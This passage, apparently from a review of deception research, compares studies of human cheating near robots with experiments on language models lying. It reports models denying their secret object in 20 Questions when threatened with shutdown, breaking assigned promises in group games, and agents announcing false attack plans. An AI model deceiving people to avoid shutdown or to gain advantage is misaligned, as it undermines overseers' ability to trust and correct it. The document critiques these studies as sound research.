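People told the truth in 73% of turns on average, with individual rates from 47% to 96%. They may have done so to avoid risk rather than because they disliked lying, since the truth paid a guaranteed five cents and a lie was a gamble with the same average payoff. People lied more often after iCub made a mistake, when lying meant telling it that it was right, than after it chose correctly. They may have found it easier to overlook a mistake than to deny that iCub was right.

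People who had just lied were more likely to tell the truth on the next turn if the robot looked at them than if it looked away. After a true reply, the robot's gaze made no detectable difference. The first result needs repeating because its p-value was 0.025, exactly the threshold the researchers had set to correct for running two tests.

Schellen and colleagues interpret the effect as a response to eye contact, and they note that the robot's gaze did not depend on whether it had caught the lie. But the robot looked at people after two-thirds of their false replies and only one-third of their true ones. An attentive participant could have noticed this, concluded that the robot looked up when it suspected a lie, and perhaps become more honest for fear of losing money. An experiment in which the robot looked up equally often after lies and truths could separate the two explanations.

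Only 17 of the 33 participants believed that the video was live. The effect might be stronger with a robot in the room, although participants who doubted the video was live could also have treated the gaze as a signal built into a computer game. Among the 27 people with usable recordings, neither heart rate nor skin conductance differed significantly between lies and truths.

Petisca (2020), in *Using social robots to encourage honest behaviours*, a doctoral thesis, examined what a robot has to do to discourage cheating. The participants did simple tasks in which they were tempted to take more than the rules allowed. The robot was a bystander, so they were not deceiving an opponent. Four of the six studies tested behaviour:

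| Study | What the robot did | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked at the participant in silence | Less cheating |
| 1 | Made small talk | No reduction |
| 2 | Looked at the participant from a video, at home | As much cheating as among people alone at home |
| 3 | Showed that it knew what the participant was doing, and reacted | Cheating fell over the course of the game |
| 4 | As in study 3, after encouraging people to think about their relationships | No further reduction |

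It seems odd that a silent robot discouraged cheating better than a talkative one. Petisca suggests that a robot should either hide the limits of its abilities or show that it can catch a cheat. A robot that chats while people cheat reveals that it hasn't noticed, but people can't tell how much a silent robot understands. Small talk might also have made the robot seem friendlier and less likely to report anyone. Testing a robot that made the same small talk but occasionally mentioned the participant's last move would help show which explanation is right.

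The result for the aware robot may also have occurred because participants cared mainly about what the experimenter thought, and a robot that can recognize cheating could report it to the experimenter. An earlier study by Hoffman and colleagues, cited by Maréchal and colleagues, found that a watching robot reduced cheating about as much as a watching person did.

In her last two studies, Petisca asked people for their opinions on being dishonest with a robot. They considered it wrong but expected to feel little guilt. They attributed such dishonesty to the robot's limited abilities, its lack of presence and a general human tendency to cheat. They expected other people to be dishonest but placed themselves near the middle of the scale. Describing the robot as caring did not change their answers. The low expected guilt fits the coin-toss results, although people's predictions of their own behaviour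 are poor evidence of what they would do.

### A shutdown threat in 20 Questions

Researchers can copy a conversation with a language model and continue each copy differently, which is impossible with a person. Marioriyad and colleagues used this to find lies in a game of 20 Questions. They told a model to choose an object from a short list and keep it throughout the game. The paper's title includes the words "Human-AI Games", but a program played against the model, not a person, and its questions were written in advance.

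Suppose the list is apple, banana, orange and pear, and the model secretly chooses the pear. The program first asks a few questions that fit every fruit on the list, such as whether people can eat it. It then makes four copies of the conversation and asks about a different fruit in each. An honest model says no three times and yes once. A model that says no in all four copies has denied its own choice in one of them. No copy contains the answers from the other three, so the model can't see the contradiction.

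The researchers tested three models with three sets of instructions. One set contained only the rules. Another added that the model would lose if it said yes to a question naming its object. The third warned that if it lost, it would be "immediately terminated and shut down". The table shows the share of games in which the model denied every object:

| Instructions | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen-3-235B |
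|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Definition of losing | 0% | 1.28% | 0.32% |
| Threat of shutdown | 0% | 26.72% | 42.00% |

Defining a loss had almost no effect, accounting for about four denials by Gemini and one by Qwen in 300 games each. The threat had a large effect on Gemini and Qwen but none on GPT-4o.

The 300 games per condition are weaker evidence than the number suggests because they used only ten lists of objects. The researchers repeated each list in every possible order and set the models to avoid random variation. A list of five planets can be ordered in 120 ways, so planets accounted for 120 of the 300 games, while cutlery and stationery accounted for six each. Without the planet games, the rates would still be about 40% for Qwen and 24% for Gemini, so that list alone does not explain the result. But the rates varied greatly between lists. Under the threat,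 Qwen denied every object in 17% of games about vehicles and 67% of games about animals. Ten lists are too few to predict the rate for new ones.

A denial in every copy might also come from changing the secret instead of lying about it. When asked about the pear, the model could write down "apple" as its chosen object for that turn and then truthfully say that its object was not a pear. This would break the rule against changing objects, but it would not be a lie. The test counts both cases as deception. Comparing the objects written down before and after the copying would separate them.

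The threat may have worked by changing how the models understood the task, even if they didn't value survival. A threat of termination makes winning sound more important than a plain definition of losing does, and it resembles the start of many stories about machines that fight to stay on. Researchers could test this by replacing the threat with an equally dramatic reward for winning. GPT-4o's perfect score is also ambiguous, because the model may have been committed to honesty or may not have worked out that a false answer would save it. All three models are now well behind the best, so these rates don't describe current models.

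### Promises the models did not make

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games for groups of three, four or five players. Only one model took part in each test, and the other players were hypothetical. The researchers told the model what it and the other players had "publicly announced", then asked what it would actually do. They instructed it to maximize its own outcome, and breaking its promise carried no penalty.

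On average, the models broke 56.6% of these promises:

| Model | Three players | Five players | Average for three to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.8% | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5% | 57.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.3% | 59.4% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 54.4% | 56.7% | 55.5% |
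| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 52.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 32.5% | 25.1% | 29.4% |

These broken promises are not strictly lies, because the models did not make the announcements themselves. Shi and colleagues assigned them so that every model would face the same situations. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. But a model that writes its own announcement could pick one it means to keep.

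Assigning the promises also largely determines how many the players break. The researchers paired every possible promise with every relevant situation, so in a game with two options, a player that ignores its promise will break exactly half of the promises, because the other half match what it wants to do. In a game with six options, it will break five out of six. Over the six games, this comes to 66.7%, which is exactly the rate for GPT-5-mini.

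The next table averages the published rates across the nine models and compares them with a player who pays no attention to its promise:

| Game | What players decide | Broken with three players | Broken with five players | Player who ignores promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to bear a cost that saves everyone from a larger one | 35% | 41% | 50% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Whether to order an expensive dish when all split the bill | 50% | 52% | 50% |
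| El Farol Bar | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 70% | 67% | 50% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to take from a lake that may collapse | 68% | 69% | 83% |
| Public Goods | How many tokens to give to a shared fund | 56% | 54% | 83% |
| Weakest Link | How hard to work when the lowest effort sets the reward | 61% | 60% | 83% |

In four of the games, the models kept their promises more often than players who ignored their own promises would. This might be a weak form of honesty, or it might be a tendency to repeat a number that appears in the prompt. The second explanation would help explain why the difference is largest in the games with six options. The overall figure of 56.6% is therefore poor evidence that the models set out to deceive.

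El Farol Bar is the exception. With three players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke every promise, staying home when it had supposedly announced that it would go and going when it had supposedly announced that it would stay home. Half of these reversals would have left it worse off if the other players had kept their word, so it was not simply choosing the most profitable response to their announced plans. It may have predicted that they would change their plans too.

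Group size made little difference on average. Shi and colleagues report that overall rates changed by less than 3.3 percentage points between three and five players, but DeepSeek's rate rose by 7.7 points and Qwen3-30B's fell by 7.4. In a two-option game with three players, each model faced only six situations, so one different choice could move its overall rate by almost three points. The researchers found no steady trend when they extended the two-option games to ten players.

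Shi and colleagues also found that the models broke promises for profit 72.9% of the time when they could do so without harming the group, but only 38.4% of the time when the profit came at the group's expense. The researchers take this as a sign that most models are less willing to harm the others.

The comparison is misleading because in some games a completely selfish player would also choose the harmless option. In Weakest Link, a player who has promised more effort than the others earns the most by cutting back to the lowest effort anyone else has announced, which doesn't hurt the group. Cutting back further could still earn more than keeping the promise, so it counts as a chance to gain by harming the group, but it earns less than matching the lowest announcement. A player who passes up that chance may therefore be maximizing its own payoff, with no concern for the group.

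Public Goods is a better test of whether models consider others, because breaking a promise for profit in that game always harms the group. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke nearly every promise to contribute, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke about half, and Qwen3-30B broke none. Some models may have held back to avoid harming others, but Qwen3-30B did harm the group by breaking some promises in Diner's Dilemma. The models were also told to maximize their own outcome, so it is hard to tell whether those that broke nearly every promise were indifferent to harm or just following the instruction.

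The models' written reasoning suggests that they often overlooked the promise. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate how far 20,428 explanations of broken promises acknowledged the change, and most showed little or no awareness of it. A model may not write down everything that affects its choice, but this is what one would expect if the models treated an announcement they had not made as irrelevant.

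### Permission to lie

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game without human players in which the agents made their own announcements. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini each controlled industry and an army, and they shared a natural environment that their activity used up. Each could attack one neighbour per turn and steal its industry. If the environment ran out, everyone lost.

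On each turn, an agent told its neighbours whom it would attack next, if anyone. The researchers compared about 18,700 of these announcements with what happened on the following turn. Agents without explicit permission to lie acted differently from their announcements 44% of the time. When the prompt said they were allowed to lie, the rate rose to 65%.

An agent could make a false announcement by threatening an attack and not carrying it out, naming one target and attacking another, or promising peace and then attacking. Most of the overall increase with permission to lie came from agents naming one target and attacking another, which doubled from 17% to 34% of all announcements. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up only about 0.4% to 2% of announcements in all conditions.

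Bhandary and colleagues conclude that deception emerges without permission and that permission increases it. The increase is good evidence that the prompt matters, but the 44% is not a lie rate, because an agent announces its plan a full turn before it acts. A sensible agent would change its mind if, in the meantime, its target built a larger army or lost its industry to someone else. GPT-5-mini is also the model that, in tests by Shi and colleagues, acted exactly as if its assigned promises did not exist. As with broken promises in Diplomacy, researchers could identify the lies only from a record of each agent's private plan.

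Betrayal may also look rarer than it was, because the researchers divide the number of broken peace promises by the number of all announcements, including threats. If agents seldom promised peace, they had few chances to break a promise. The share of peace promises that they broke would be a fairer measure.

In some runs, agents could see a record of how truthful each neighbour had been. This reduced attacks after promises of peace but left the overall rate of false announcements about the same. Telling agents how much of the shared environment remained led them to make more empty threats and misname their targets less often, but 65% to 70% of announcements were false in both conditions.

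### Do people and models respond to the same things?

None of the experiments in this section gave people and language models the same task, so their rates of lying can't be compared. It is still possible to compare which way each circumstance pushed them. The table includes Gneezy's experiment, in which people could lie about which of two options paid a stranger more:

| Circumstance | People | Language models |
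|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes for the liar | More lies when a lie earned more (Gneezy) | More denials by two of three models under a shutdown threat (Marioriyad and colleagues) |
| Greater harm to others | Fewer lies when a lie cost the stranger more (Gneezy) | In Public Goods, some models broke nearly every promise to contribute, while one broke none (Shi and colleagues) |
| Risk of exposure | Less cheating near a robot that noticed it (Petisca) | No overall change when neighbours could see past truthfulness (Bhandary and colleagues) |
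| Human or machine partner | More lies to a machine (Maréchal and colleagues) | Not varied |

Higher stakes seem to increase lying in both people and language models, but the stakes are very different. Gneezy's participants could keep their money. A shutdown threat is only a sentence in a model's prompt, and nothing happens to the model if it loses. A closer comparison would be to give a model Gneezy's game with the same amounts. The amounts would still be only numbers to the model, so the useful result would be whether raising them changed its lying in the same direction as people's.

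It is even less certain that people and language models respond differently to exposure. A participant may feel ashamed when a robot catches them cheating, but a prompt that lists a neighbour's past truthfulness has no obvious equivalent to that shame. Agents in the sustainability game could also gain from misleading their neighbours despite their records. Social pressure doesn't offer a comparison either, because its reported effect in Among Us may only reflect longer games.

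The easiest circumstance to study in both people and language models is whether the opponent is a person or a program. Researchers could tell players that they face a person in some games and a program in others, and keep everything else the same. People might lie less to a person because they dislike lying or want to look honest. A model that did the same might be following what it had learned about how people behave, or safety training that specifically concerns humans.

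Two-player Bluff could test how the risk of being caught and the type of opponent together affect lying. Researchers could deal people and models the same opening hands, tell them how often the opponent challenges, and say whether that opponent is human. A player who cares only about the card lead should switch from a four-card lie to an honest pair once the chance of a challenge passes one in three. Players who switch at a lower chance are accepting a smaller average lead to avoid lying or getting caught, and researchers could compare the switching point directly between people and models.
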